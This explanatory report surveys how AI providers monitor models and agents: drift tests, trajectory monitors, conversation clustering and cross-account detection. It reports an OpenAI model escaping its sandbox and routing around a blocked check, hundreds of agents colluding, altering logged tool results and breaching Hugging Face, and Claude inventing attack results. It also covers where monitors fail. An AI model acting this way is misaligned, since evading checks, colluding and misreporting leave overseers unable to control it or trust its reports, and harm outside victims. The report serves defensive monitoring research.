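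### A similar case in 2026

Claude Code had another decline in quality in spring 2026, even though the underlying models hadn't changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the software around them:

| Change | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
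| Bug in clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | The model became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms depended on when people used the product and which features they used. As in 2025, Anthropic struggled to distinguish the first complaints from normal variation, and its evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first.

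The bug with old reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that starts a new session for each task would miss it. The instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one test. If that meant a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, a reliable comparison would need about 3,800 independent tasks on each side, far more than many coding benchmarks contain.

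Anthropic responded by requiring a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions. It also plans to gradually release changes that could reduce quality, and wants more of its staff to use the public version.

The tests by Chauvin and colleagues would probably have missed this decline as well, because they send short prompts directly to a model, and Anthropic says direct access to its models was unaffected. Customers who depend on a complete product need to test that product, including in long and interrupted sessions.

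### Changes in users, models and judges

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible causes of a change in live traffic other than a new model, including new kinds of prompts, different users, updated document collections, and changes to tools or refusal policies.

Suppose 20% of a service's requests are medical questions, of which the model refuses 6%, and it refuses 1% of everything else. The overall refusal rate can rise from 2% to 2.5% in two ways:

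| | Medical share of requests | Medical questions refused | Other requests refused | Overall rate | Rate with the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 6% | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Users ask more medical questions | 30% | 6% | 1% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Model refuses more medical questions | 20% | 8.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The last column weights the current refusal rate of each type by that type's original share of requests, so a shift in the mix of types doesn't affect it. Testing each type separately is also more sensitive. Detecting the rise from 6% to 8.5% takes about 1,700 medical questions on each side of the comparison, which arrive in about 8,400 requests instead of 13,800. But a change in users can still look like a change in the model, for example if people start asking riskier medical questions.

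Sending a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals prevents changes in what users ask from affecting the results. If the answers to the fixed prompts change, the cause must be in the model or the system that serves it. If only live traffic changes, the users are the more likely cause. However, the fixed set becomes less representative of real use as users find new applications.

When a language model scores the answers, that judge can change too. Li checks for this with a fixed set of old answers that people have already scored. The current judge rescores them at regular intervals. One betting test tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones, and another tracks the quality of live answers. Neither users nor the monitored model can affect the old answers, so a shift in that gap suggests that the judge has changed. If both tests raise an alarm within a set interval, the method attributes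 the alarms to the judge, because the judge's scores are no longer reliable evidence about the model.

Li tested this by replacing one version of a Gemini judge with another. The method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions instead, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs, provided that it waited for up to 300 more items before attributing the change to the monitored model. These runs used existing collections of answers, so accuracy on live traffic could be lower.

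Li also tested a mild decline in quality on only one topic. Separate tests for each topic detected it, but a test that combined all topics never did, even when a stronger judge checked 30% of the answers.

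## Patterns in the sequence of an agent's actions

Comparing periods shows how a model behaves on average, but a single session can also go wrong through a series of actions that are each permitted. Suppose an office agent is allowed to read files and send email. If it reads the salary file and then emails the contents to a stranger, it has leaked data. A rule that checks each request separately could prevent this only by banning email or file access, which would leave the agent of little use.

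Operators can't list every acceptable sequence of actions in advance. An agent with 20 tools can make 20⁵ = 3.2 million different sequences of five calls, not counting differences in the inputs to each tool. Trajectory monitors therefore either learn what normal sequences look like or use a language model to judge whether the actions fit the task.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying.

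In one test, the user told the model to post its results only on the chat service Slack, but the task's public instructions said to submit them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its results on GitHub. Coding agents routinely submit code to GitHub, but this submission was wrong because of the user's earlier instruction and the model's escape from the sandbox.

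In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its task. After a check blocked the first attempt, it found a different route, on which each step could look acceptable by itself. It openly stated in its comments and reasoning that it was working around the check. The evidence of its intent was therefore in the trajectory, which a check on single actions doesn't cover.

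OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm therefore interrupts the session without ending it, and the user reviewing it knows what the agent was supposed to do. But this arrangement only works when the agent acts against its user's wishes, because a user who was misusing the agent would tell it to continue.

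To test the monitor, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and that all the missed ones had low severity. In one missed action, the model explored other running machines without a good reason. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, which did no damage because it timed out.

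These replays are weak evidence of how well the monitor works. OpenAI didn't publish the detection rate, the false-alarm rate or the number of situations it replayed. The model doesn't always repeat an unwanted action in a replay, so chance could explain some of the difference. OpenAI had also designed its safeguards in response to these failures, so the results are little evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones. The company was still adjusting the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were probably common enough to bother users.

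### Learned models of normal sequences

Other monitors learn from records of past trajectories. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small neural network on 5,752 normal trajectories. One part of the network converts the task into 128 numbers. Another processes the agent's steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and reconstructs the steps from those numbers. Training moves each task's numbers closer to those of its own trajectory and away from those of other trajectories, and reduces reconstruction errors. If a trajectory doesn't suit its task, its numbers should then be far from the task's numbers. If its steps don't fit together, the reconstruction should have larger errors.

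Advani reports results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if both are high. The network reached 0.92 with both parts of its training, 0.82 when it learned only to match tasks with trajectories, and 0.75 when it learned only to reconstruct steps. Advani also compared it with simpler detectors and with language models acting as judges:

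| Method | F1 | Time per trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest (a standard anomaly detector) on averaged steps | 0.53 | under 1 ms |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2 as judge | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.92 | 735 ms |

The isolation forest did badly because averaging the steps diluted the unusual ones. The judges were about as accurate as the network but roughly 20 times slower. The slower speed may matter more for cost than for safety, since an agent that takes several seconds per step could easily wait half a second for a verdict. Two of the judges date from 2024, so newer ones may be more accurate.

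These scores are based on synthetic anomalies, which GPT-5 made by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into normal trajectories, for example a search for new apps to download while the agent was changing a customer's phone contract. Real failures may be much less conspicuous. Advani also set the alarm threshold using anomalies that GPT-5 had made in the same way, which probably improved the network's test results.

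On two outside collections, the network detected 86% of 3,802 anomalous trajectories from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither collection included normal trajectories, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. On the synthetic test, the published precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, if 1 in 1,000 trajectories were anomalous, only about 2% of flags would be correct.

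Performance also fell as trajectories got longer, from an F1 of 0.96 on those with two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten. The network compresses every trajectory, whatever its length, into 128 numbers, so a long but normal one is harder to reconstruct and looks more anomalous. Ten steps is short for many agents. In Mehta's study of coding tasks, Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 82 steps.

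In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to identify the first step that went wrong, so that the agent can return to the point before it and try again. Training the model requires labelled examples of both normal and anomalous trajectories, so it is a classifier in the sense used earlier. To make the anomalies, the researchers damaged one step of a normal trajectory and had a language model write a continuation consistent with the damage, so they knew where each error began. The resulting collection has 63,484 trajectories. Half are anomalous, and these include failed tasks, wasted steps, and agents that continue when they should stop.

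The trained model had an average F1 of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without this training. More than one in six of its verdicts were still wrong, on a test where half the trajectories were anomalous. The trained model identified the right step and gave a matching description of the error in 54% of cases, while models without this training did so in less than 10%.

Liu and colleagues then left one of the five task types out of training and tested the model on it. Detection was almost as good as with full training, at 83.1% against 83.8%, but the share of errors the model located fell from 53% to 38%. An operator with a new kind of agent might therefore get useful warnings before getting reliable guidance on where to restart it. Returning an agent to an earlier step also doesn't undo outside effects such as sent emails. The researchers report no speed figures, and the anomalies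 they studied are mistakes and inefficiency, so the results provide little evidence about detecting attacks.

### Profiles of tool order

A third design builds an explicit profile of which tools normally follow which. *TraceAegis* gives the example of a clinic's agent that sends patients to the right department. The agent normally looks up the patient's symptoms, analyses the description, and then recommends a department. The profile puts tools on levels according to this order. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may call the tools for those two departments in either order, so they share a level. This allows some natural variation without relaxing the order in the rest of the profile.

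The monitor first checks the order in which the agent calls its tools. A run fails this check if it recommends a department before looking up any symptoms. If the order is acceptable, a second check tests whether the content makes sense. For example, it flags a run that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

The test data covered healthcare and corporate purchasing, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal behaviours in each. The monitor's F1 scores were 0.93 and 0.96. It also detected attacks by a technology company's own security testers, which is some evidence beyond the constructed examples. However, nearly a fifth of the test behaviours were abnormal, a much higher share than most operators would see.

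Profiles of this kind probably suit agents with specialised tools and a settled workflow. A coding agent can do most of its work through a single command-line tool, so the order of its tool names gives very little information. The design also keeps every learned relationship between tools, including any learned from abnormal runs in the reference records.

### Judges that read the history

A language-model judge doesn't need a collection of past trajectories. The operator gives it instructions and access to the session's history, and it scores how suspicious the session looks. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford, published in October 2026, compares 17 configurations of such monitors and guard models on about 6,200 records of agent sessions. It covers prompt injection and harmful tasks that a user splits into requests that each look harmless.

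The main measure of accuracy is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The 52% and 99% in the first section were AUCs of 0.52 and 0.99.

AUC gives no credit for timing, so the researchers also defined a **harm window**. It opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In their running example, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and completes the theft of data at message 68. A first flag at message 1 would come too early and one at message 71 too late. The table shows results with the model Gemma 4 as the monitor, where recall and timing allow false alarms on up to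 10% of harmless records:

| What the monitor scores | Divided tasks: AUC | Recall | First flag in window | Injection: AUC | Recall | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, without history | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| The intent of the requests, with history | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | – | – |
| The agent's action, with history | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | over 99% | 95% |
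| Suspicious passages extracted from the history | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | over 99% | 90% |

For monitors that judge actions, reading the history raised recall on divided tasks from 78% to 94%. Recall without the history was surprisingly high, which suggests that many harmful tasks in these records include at least one step that looks suspicious by itself.

The monitor that judged the intent of the requests had the best AUC on divided tasks, but on injection its false alarm rate was at least 63% at every threshold. Testing it only on divided tasks would not have revealed this problem.

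Every monitor timed its flags poorly on divided tasks, and nearly all the misplaced flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of these flags and found that many marked preparatory steps that caused no direct harm, and that in one case nothing harmful had happened. Injection was easier to time because the harm typically begins and ends within two messages.

A late flag can't prevent irreversible harm, although it may still help to stop the next session. The effect of an early flag depends on what the operator does with it. If the monitor ends the session automatically, an early flag prevents the harm. If the flag goes to a reviewer, they may find nothing wrong yet and let the agent continue. The benchmark scores only the first flag, and gives it zero if it is either early or late. That seems too harsh for a monitor that keeps running after a reviewer has dismissed its first flag.

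Some early flags also come only just before the window opens. The monitor that judges intent often flags the user's message just before the agent acts on it, and adjusting for this makes its timing about as good as that of the monitor that judges actions. Opening the window four messages earlier improved the results of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. However, the researchers used the test data to choose the best threshold for timing. With a threshold set in advance, Gemma's timing scores on divided tasks were about 12 points lower on average.

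The benchmark also includes 1,644 records in which the agent begins the same way but then refuses. With most models, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the records in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The monitors seem to react partly to how harmful the conversation sounds, even when instructed to judge what the agent does. Users flagged this way would face an interruption or a review after the agent had already declined their requests.

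The records are synthetic, and language models also labelled where the harm began in divided tasks. When two models labelled the same 40 records, they chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them, so part of the poor timing may come from disagreement about where the harm began.

### Groups of agents and the Hugging Face incident

Someone who reads each trajectory separately can still miss what agents do together. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents in these tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

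METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents should have had no contact with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the board and written over a thousand messages. One agent sent about a tenth of all task assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to that agent.

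The total comes to about 58 messages per agent over five days, which is unremarkable by itself. The anomaly is easier to see at group level, because isolated agents should exchange no messages. A monitor that counted how many agents read something another agent had written would have had a baseline of zero. Other systems lack such a simple baseline. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company trains its models to work together through an official tool, so a monitor of those agents would have to tell normal from abnormal cooperation.

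The report also shows that the trouble was concentrated around tasks that no model had ever solved. These were 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part. An operator could use both patterns to decide which agents to watch more closely, although OpenAI found them only afterwards.

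The alerts at the time concerned side effects of what the agents were doing:

| Date | What staff or their tools noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet against the rules | None mentioned |
| 27 June | A security tool reported a port sweep, in which a program probes many network connections | Responders traced it to the test and found a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
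| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents made a shared server unavailable | Staff took the server offline and made changes, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual requests related to identity and access | Staff stopped the tests and on 20 July found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face |

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. At least one of these was a failure of escalation that a better detector would not have fixed. Responders knew about a message board in June, but OpenAI says the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July.

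The incident is also a less clear case for group-level monitoring than it seems from the numbers. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they had discovered other agents, so a monitor that read one trajectory at a time could have detected this. In preliminary experiments, a model that OpenAI uses in its products to review risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Group-level monitoring mainly helps by showing the extent of the problem. A reviewer who saw only one flagged trajectory might have concluded that a single agent was cheating on a test, when hundreds were working together. OpenAI knew which agents it had launched, whereas a provider looking for coordination between customers' accounts first needs a way to link those accounts.

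Since the incident, OpenAI has extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and sequences of actions to training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI claims this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. No outside group has confirmed this, and METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI also improved its detection of this behaviour with hindsight, so the claim is weaker evidence that the system would catch a different incident than that it would catch a repeat of this one.

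METR used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days on this analysis, which drew mostly on about 1,300 transcripts and the message board's contents. That is around $300 per transcript, though a monitor that read each one only once would cost far less. The investigators warn that the AI agents they used for much of the analysis were often unreliable.

A trajectory monitor needs an accurate record, and the two reports differ on whether this record was accurate. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents altered the recorded results of some tool calls, all in small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. The reports may be describing different logs, but an operator would need to settle the question before relying on either.

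## Finding coordinated use by summarising and clustering conversations

METR's analysis of the Hugging Face incident cost about $300 per transcript, which no provider could afford for millions of ordinary conversations. A cheaper approach is to have a language model summarise each conversation and then look for patterns in the summaries. This is done afterwards, so it can't stop the first harmful request, but it can show what an account or group of accounts has been doing.

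### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic's method for monitoring computer use, which the click-farm example introduced, is called hierarchical summarization. It has three steps:

1. A model summarises each interaction. The original may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, while the summary has a few hundred. It covers what the user wanted, any effects in the real world, and details such as the language.
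2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the types of use and possible harms. The report cites interactions that illustrate its conclusions.
3. The model also assigns a harm tier, using definitions and examples in its instructions. Anthropic uses the tier to decide which reports people should review.

Suppose an account has 300 interactions of 20,000 tokens each. The full record is 6 million tokens long, but 300 summaries of 300 tokens each total only 90,000, which a model can read at once. Each summary also records that the user asked for clicks on an advertisement, which a harm score of zero would not show. The second step can therefore detect that this happened 300 times.

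Reviewers first read the report on the account. If they agree that it suggests a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others, which helps them notice when the cited ones aren't typical. If the reviewers confirm the violation, Anthropic warns or bans the user.

Sumers and colleagues tested the first step by having Anthropic staff compare summaries with the original interactions. The staff rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough, including those with minor flaws. At that accuracy rate, a report based on 300 summaries would include about 12 with serious inaccuracies, although many of these would not affect the verdict.

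There is less evidence for the second step. The researchers call the reports on accounts highly reliable and mention measuring precision and recall, but they don't publish either figure. Reviewers read the report before deciding whether to open any interactions. If a report left out the harm, the review would usually end there, so the researchers can't use this procedure to measure how much harm the reports miss.

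The model is instructed to flag a list of harms and any other clearly harmful use. It flagged attempts to buy components and precursor chemicals for explosives, which the list didn't cover. A classifier trained only on the listed harms could easily have missed them. Apart from the activity of known testers, the most harmful use Anthropic found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

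Summaries of accounts can also help improve other safeguards. Anthropic summarised each of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the analysis to extend its probes to more signs of high-risk behaviour.

### How Clio groups conversations

Hierarchical summarization mostly examines one account at a time, so it can miss an operation that spreads its work over many accounts. Clio, an earlier Anthropic system, compares conversations across accounts. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

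1. Clio extracts attributes of each conversation, called facets. A simple program can count the messages, while a model identifies the language or summarises what the user asked for.
2. Another model turns the summary into an embedding, so similar requests get similar lists of numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups, often thousands. It places k centres among them, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle.
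4. A model reads a sample of summaries from each group, or cluster, and writes a title and a short description.
5. Clio arranges the clusters under broader headings, which analysts can browse as a map or a tree.

The clusters depend on which aspect of each conversation is summarised. Summaries of the topic group all requests for marketing text together, while summaries of the user's prompting style would group prompts built in the same way. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, or a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

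The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics. It assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of harmful conversations with 18 topics, accuracy was 84%. They attribute part of this drop to the test data, because the model that wrote the conversations tended to avoid producing harmful ones. In a manual check of real conversations, about 3% of those in each cluster didn't clearly belong there.

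### Coordinated accounts

In one case, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords about the same topic, sent from many different accounts. Choosing keywords is an ordinary marketing task, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used for coordinated abuse, and removed them.

Another cluster consisted of sexual role-play from many accounts that used the same complex prompt structure. Anthropic doesn't usually remove an account for a single violation of this kind, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. In a third case, staff used Clio to find several accounts reselling access to Claude.

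Similar content doesn't prove coordination, however. Thousands of students with the same homework would also form a cluster of separate accounts. To tell them from a spam operation, an investigator needs evidence that links the accounts, such as shared payment details or closely matched timing. Anthropic treats clusters as leads and takes no automatic action based on them alone.

### Agreement with existing classifiers

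Tamkin and colleagues also compared Clio with Anthropic's existing safety classifiers on 500,000 conversations. They had a model give each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

Agreement on single conversations was probably lower, because averaging cancels out random errors. Suppose both measures depend partly on the topic, but random errors add nine times as much variance as the topic does. The two measures would then have a correlation of only 0.1 on single conversations, but about 0.92 when each is averaged over 100 conversations on the same topic.

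The disagreements helped find the classifiers' mistakes. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. They also flagged harmless programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

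This comparison treats the concern score as correct, though the score is a model's judgement. The score had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on 200 conversations. Half of those conversations were chosen because the safety tools had flagged them, and such a wide mix of harmless and suspicious cases tends to raise the correlation.

### Misleading clusters

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Clio was now called Anthropic Insights and that three outside research groups had used it in a pilot. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations and received only the resulting categories and counts. Anthropic found that a poorly worded question could produce misleading categories. These errors are hard to notice when nobody can read the conversations.

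The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company withheld all results from one question because it strongly suspected that the question was badly worded.

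Cluster descriptions also sometimes "assume the worst", according to the appendix. Clio's instructions favour descriptions that state harmful behaviour clearly, which can make a safety problem look more serious than it is. When asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a problem even if everything went well. Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable", or clustering only conversations that a separate classifier has already flagged.

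Safety investigators can correct such errors more easily than the outside researchers could, because authorised staff can open the conversations. But exaggerated descriptions still waste their time, and a reviewer who reads an alarming title first may judge the conversations more harshly.

### Attempts to copy Claude

Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing it with Claude without permission, using the 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges described earlier.

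Anthropic says this traffic differed from normal use in its huge volume in a few narrow areas, its highly repetitive prompts and its focus on the abilities most valuable for training. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek also sent synchronised traffic. Anthropic detected the campaign it attributes to MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of that campaign's traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic mentions classifiers, behavioural fingerprinting and tools for finding coordinated accounts, but doesn't say whether Clio was one of them.

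Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The seventh, SenseTime, is missing from this table because Anthropic gives no count for it:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
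| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days |

The higher counts in September may reflect better detection as well as more copying.

Two of these cases show why counting requests per account isn't enough. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. That is a lot for a person, but a busy automated tool could reach it. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests a day per account.

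The content of the forwarded requests would also have looked ordinary, because ordinary customers wrote them, so clustering by topic would have scattered them among everyone else's conversations. To find such a campaign, a provider needs evidence about the accounts. Anthropic uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify accounts that belong to reselling services, then tries to attribute the traffic to a specific organisation. This can be difficult because different companies may use the same reseller. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

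The evidence is almost entirely Anthropic's own. The company says it is highly confident in its attributions and that industry partners corroborated some of the February ones. It matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, which is much more specific evidence than high traffic volume. But it hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the match.

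Anthropic competes with the accused companies and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls on advanced chips, so it also has an interest in the conclusion. The Hacker News's coverage of the February accusations includes no response from the three companies and no independent assessment. It mentions that Google had reported similar attempts to copy its Gemini models using more than 100,000 prompts. Google's report makes such copying more plausible in general, but it isn't evidence of who was behind the accounts at Anthropic.

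### The 2025 espionage case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Its software divided the attacks into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own.

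Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them. The report gives little detail on how they connected separate sessions, but it mentions several patterns that are visible only across many requests:

- At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second.
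- Claude received far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material instead of explaining things to a person.
- Work continued across sessions for days. Claude kept structured notes on the systems it had discovered and the passwords and other credentials it had collected, so a later session could resume where an earlier one had stopped.

Notes like these could be strong evidence for linking sessions, because two sessions that refer to the same stolen credentials very probably belong to the same operation. Anthropic doesn't mention using them this way. The request rate is weaker evidence of wrongdoing. It shows that software was directing the work, but a company's authorised, automated test of its own security could produce requests just as quickly.

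The investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data. During the attack, Claude had often exaggerated its results and occasionally invented them, so the attackers had to check everything it claimed. For example, some of the credentials it reported stealing didn't work. A summary that accurately repeated such claims would therefore misstate the damage.

### Privacy and data retention

Analysing conversations together lets a provider learn much more about its users than checking them one at a time would. Clio has four protections for users' privacy. Its models must leave private information out of both the conversation summaries and the cluster descriptions. Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes any cluster that still contains private details.

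In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

These protections can also hide misuse. A minimum number of accounts per cluster would exclude from the results an operation that used only two or three accounts. When Anthropic runs Clio for safety, it therefore drops the minimum sizes and the final check, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Users' privacy then depends mainly on how few staff have access and how carefully they use it.

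The investigation into copying shows how much such staff can learn. Anthropic's September report describes an engineer who was building an internal system for a major Chinese state-owned company. The requests contained internal code and working credentials from several companies. The engineer thought the requests were going to Moonshot's model and, according to Anthropic, could not have known that they reached Claude.

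Researchers disagree about whether Clio's protections are strong enough even for research. Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. They identified none, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio and correctly extracted the medical history from up to 65% of artificial medical chats, knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult in practice to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit didn't test it, and that opening Clio to more researchers gives attackers more opportunity and motive. Neither study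 shows how well the live system would withstand a determined attacker, because the audit examined real published results and the attack used artificial chats on a copy of the system.

The method also needs stored conversations, and some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep them. Clio's safety runs include some traffic from software that connects directly to Anthropic's models, but exclude trusted organisations with these agreements. If someone misused such an organisation's account, the activity wouldn't appear in any cluster. To cover these accounts, a monitor would have to gather its evidence while handling each request and keep only what the agreement allowed, such as a score.

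### Rare harms

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations a month and clusters a random million of them. A lone request for help with a nerve agent has a 1% chance of being in the sample. If it is, k-means will still assign it to the nearest cluster, which might contain 500 conversations about chemistry homework. If the model names that cluster from 50 of its summaries, there is a 10% chance that this one is included. The overall chance that the model sees it is 0.1%, and even then the description will probably be about homework, because it is based on common themes. An operation with 50,000 conversations would contribute about 500 to the same sample, enough to form a cluster.

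Clustering is more likely to find coordinated use if the data is first narrowed to one subject. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude select conversations about American politics and voting, and then clustered only those. Most of the conversations were harmless, but some clusters led Anthropic to look more closely and remove accounts. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid. Someone has to know which subject to look at, so this approach is less suited to harms that nobody expects.

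Hierarchical summarization depends less on repetition, because it summarises every interaction it covers and can assign a harm tier to a single one. A seriously harmful request could still get lost when the model condenses hundreds of summaries into one report, as it could in an average of scores. Giving each interaction its own tier avoids this, but then the monitor is using a request-level signal.

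## Linking related requests across accounts in real time

Clio and hierarchical summarization examine conversations after the model has answered. To prevent harm, a provider has to judge a request while the user is still waiting. If one actor works through several accounts, some of the evidence for that judgement is in the other accounts' histories.

A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier requests and uses it to judge the current one. The simplest kind keeps a separate record for each account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested one that stores up to 30 of an account's most suspicious prompts and gives them to a language model whenever a new prompt arrives. With Llama 3 70B as that model, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for simulated users with 10 to 400 prompts each. A smaller guard model improved much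 less, from 0.76 to 0.79. Because the record starts empty for every new account, this kind of monitor can't use activity from other accounts.

The monitor also has very little time. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, note that a check adds no visible delay if it finishes while the model is still processing the request. If the check waits for the answer, the system must either hold back finished text or risk showing the user part of an answer that it later blocks.

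### How the monitor handles a request

A later monitor by Brown and colleagues, from May 2026, shares one memory among all accounts. It works in six steps:

1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and rates how suspicious they are from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster and picks the most similar one. If even that cluster isn't similar enough, the monitor opens a new one. Otherwise, it adjusts the centre to take account of the new request.
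4. It stores the request and its score in the cluster's memory, unless an identical entry is already there.
5. It checks whether the request's own score is high, or whether the cluster's k highest scores add up to more than a limit. If neither is true, the request goes through.
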